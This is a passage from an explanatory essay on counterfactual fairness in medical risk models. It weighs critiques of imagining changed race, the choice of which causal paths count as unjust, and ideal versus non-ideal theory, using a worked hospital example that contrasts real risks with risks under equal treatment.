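This is a good answer for loans, where money can make up for much of the harm. Nobody can compensate a patient who dies because her doctor relied on a risk estimate that was too low. But a hospital can still take on some of the burden by offering closer monitoring or longer rehabilitation to patients whom other clinics treated badly, and it needs to know patients' real risk to identify them.

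### Can anyone switch a person's race?

Counterfactual fairness requires developers to imagine the same person with a different race, and critics doubt that this makes sense. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) summarises the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that counterfactual causal models are the wrong tool for detecting discrimination. She and the philosopher Lily Hu have suggested that diagrams showing what constitutes a social category, rather than what it causes, may be needed instead.

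Kasirzadeh and Smart's own argument depends on what race is. Scientists and philosophers have widely rejected the view that race is a biological trait like blood type, which someone could at least imagine changing on its own. Some think races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists think history and power created racial categories. If being Black in the United States is partly a matter of how other people treat you, a developer can't change a woman's race without also changing some of that treatment.

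Suppose the warehouse worker is Black, and a developer wants to know what her risk would have been had she been white. If the imagined woman keeps the same parents, neighbourhood and job, the comparison leaves out any harm racism did to her through them. Changing them makes it unclear in what sense she is the same patient. Kasirzadeh and Smart add that people can disagree about which imagined world is most like the real one, and so about whether a counterfactual is true. They want developers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted and what they held fixed.

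Kusner and colleagues treat "race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, experimenters can change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on a job application. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed account of perceived race either. This objection seems too demanding, since such an experiment can show that employers discriminate without a complete theory of race. But it measures only the effect of a name, which is much less than the effect of living one's whole life as a member of another group.

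The objection has less force against estimates of equal treatment, which involve changing what clinicians do, not anyone's race. Bothmann and colleagues don't change anyone's race either, but they have to estimate everything that ethnicity affects, so they have to say what ethnicity is.

### Which causes count as unjust?

Anyone who models a fairer world has to choose which effects of group membership to remove. Kusner and colleagues mention versions of their definition that remove only the effects that occur through unfair causal paths. Bothmann and colleagues remove all effects because they think many current laws require it. In medicine, removing them all would sometimes be a mistake. Some inherited blood disorders are more common in certain ethnic groups, and a model that removed every effect of ethnicity would underestimate those groups' risk of a disease that injustice did not cause.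 Leininger and colleagues note that the framework also has a version that allows acceptable effects, but then someone has to decide which effects are acceptable.

Smoking is harder to classify. If members of one group smoke more, people may disagree about whether to blame choice, poverty or advertising aimed at the group, and a causal diagram cannot settle the disagreement.

The choice can change the answer a great deal, as the table shows for the worse-served group in the example.

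| What the constructed world removes | People ill | Death rate among the ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 18% | 36 |
| Unequal treatment | 200 | 12% | 24 |
| Bad housing and dangerous work | 150 | 18% | 27 |
| Both | 150 | 12% | 18 |

The share of blame assigned to each cause also depends on which one researchers remove first. If they remove unequal treatment first, it accounts for 12 of the 18 avoidable deaths, and housing and work together account for the other 6. If they remove housing and work first, those together account for 9 and unequal treatment for the other 9.

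Warping would match the worse-served group to the better-served one, which had 200 illnesses and 24 deaths. It would therefore predict 24 deaths for the worse-served group rather than 18, unless a difference such as age explained the gap. A world in which group membership has no effect is not always a world without injustice, because without injustice the worse-served group might have been healthier than the better-served one.

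Bothmann and colleagues see the need for moral choices as an advantage, because their method presents those choices to people who are not machine learning experts. This is a fair reply to critics who think developers should predict the world as it is, since leaving every causal path in the model is also a choice, which developers can make without noticing.

### Does an ideal world help repair this one?

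Political philosophers distinguish two ways of thinking about justice. In ideal theory, they describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. In non-ideal theory, they start from particular injustices, look for their causes and work out who can put them right. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) argues that most work on fair algorithms is a small-scale version of ideal theory and has the same problems.

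Closing a gap without understanding its cause can make matters worse. Fazelpour and Lipton describe earlier research on algorithms for selecting applicants to a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithms had to select men and women at equal rates but could not use applicants' sex. They met the target by favouring applicants to subfields that many women already chose. This left women who applied to male-dominated subfields, where women were most needed, worse off.

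Comparing groups can also miss harm done to everyone. A judge who refuses parole to all defendants treats every group alike but still wrongs many defendants. In the earlier example of undiagnosed disease, equal testing would leave 40 sick people undiagnosed in each group, and comparing the groups would not reveal the problem.

Fazelpour and Lipton's remaining objection is about responsibility. Bad housing, late diagnosis and undertreatment may all contribute to one death, but knowing how far the world is from a just one does not tell us what the landlord, the clinic and the hospital each ought to do. They think causal methods have the same problem, because tracing how race affects a prediction does not show what the person using the prediction owes the patient.

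Fazelpour and Lipton also interpret the conflict between fairness measures differently from Leininger and colleagues, who present its disappearance as a strength of the constructed world. They take the conflict as evidence that adjusting one decision-maker's predictions can't end inequalities that many others produced. In the example, warping the data would remove the conflict by giving the two groups the same death rate, but patients in hospital would still die at rates of 12% and 18%.

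Fazelpour and Lipton would keep ideals but treat them as hypotheses about how to solve a problem, and revise them if they fail. An estimate of health under equal treatment can be such a hypothesis. A health system could treat 90% of the worse-served group and see whether the group's death rate fell to the estimated 12%. If it fell only to 15%, untreated patients had probably been sicker to begin with, and the next step would be to find them earlier. Nobody can run a similar test on a prediction about a lifetime without injustice.

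### Two decisions about the same patients

Suppose a hospital has extra nursing for 100 of the 400 sick people in the two groups, and that this nursing cuts anyone's risk of death by a third. If the hospital uses the real risks, 18% in the worse-served group and 12% in the better-served one, it will give all 100 places to the worse-served group and prevent 6 deaths. If the model instead predicts 12% for everyone, the risk they might all face in a fairer world, the hospital will have no reason to prefer either group. Dividing the places equally would prevent 5 deaths, 3 in the worse-served group and 2 in the better-served one. If the hospital helped only patients with a predicted risk above 15%, no one would qualify and it would prevent no deaths.

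The real risk is therefore the better target for this decision, as it was for women at the job centre. If nursing did little for the sickest patients, the hospital should instead predict who would benefit from it. Extra nursing also doesn't replace equal treatment. Raising the share of the worse-served group that gets the drug to 90% would prevent 12 deaths, twice as many as the nursing.

Now suppose another hospital offers an operation only to patients whose risk of dying from the disease is 15% or less, because others may not live long enough to benefit. It gives the drug to 90% of the patients it accepts from each group. The 18% figure comes from clinics that treated 60% of the worse-served group. If the groups' death rates differ only because of treatment, these patients' risk at this hospital would be 12%. If the hospital used the 18% figure, it would turn away the whole group because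 other clinics had undertreated earlier patients. Similarly, the birth calculator's lower scores could discourage women from attempting labour.

But 12% is right only if better care can remove the extra risk. If untreated patients also had more severe disease, as in the other version of the example, the death rate under equal treatment would be 15%, and the hospital would underestimate the danger by using 12%. Poor care may also have done lasting damage. If years of untreated diabetes have weakened the warehouse worker's heart, the operation is more dangerous for her, and a surgeon who relies on the risk of an imaginary healthier woman could kill her. What the surgeon needs to estimate is

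benefit = risk of death without the operation − risk of death with it

with both risks calculated for the patient as she is now and for the care this hospital will give her.

Even an accurate estimate may put her behind a patient who always had good care. The hospital could accept a smaller expected benefit from patients whom the health system failed, or treat her heart first. Either policy would be a decision about justice, and the surgeon would still know her true risk.

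Neither hospital should predict for a world without bad housing and dangerous work. In that world, 50 of the worse-served group's 200 sick people would be healthy, so a model trained to predict for it would classify some people who are ill as not needing care. A government could still use an estimate for that world when deciding how much to spend on housing and how much on clinics.

The nursing programme and the surgeons could buy the same model if its developers reported both the risk under current care (18%) and the risk under equal treatment (12%). The surgeons might reject patients who could benefit if they saw only the 18%, and the nurses might never visit the people most likely to die if they saw only the 12%.
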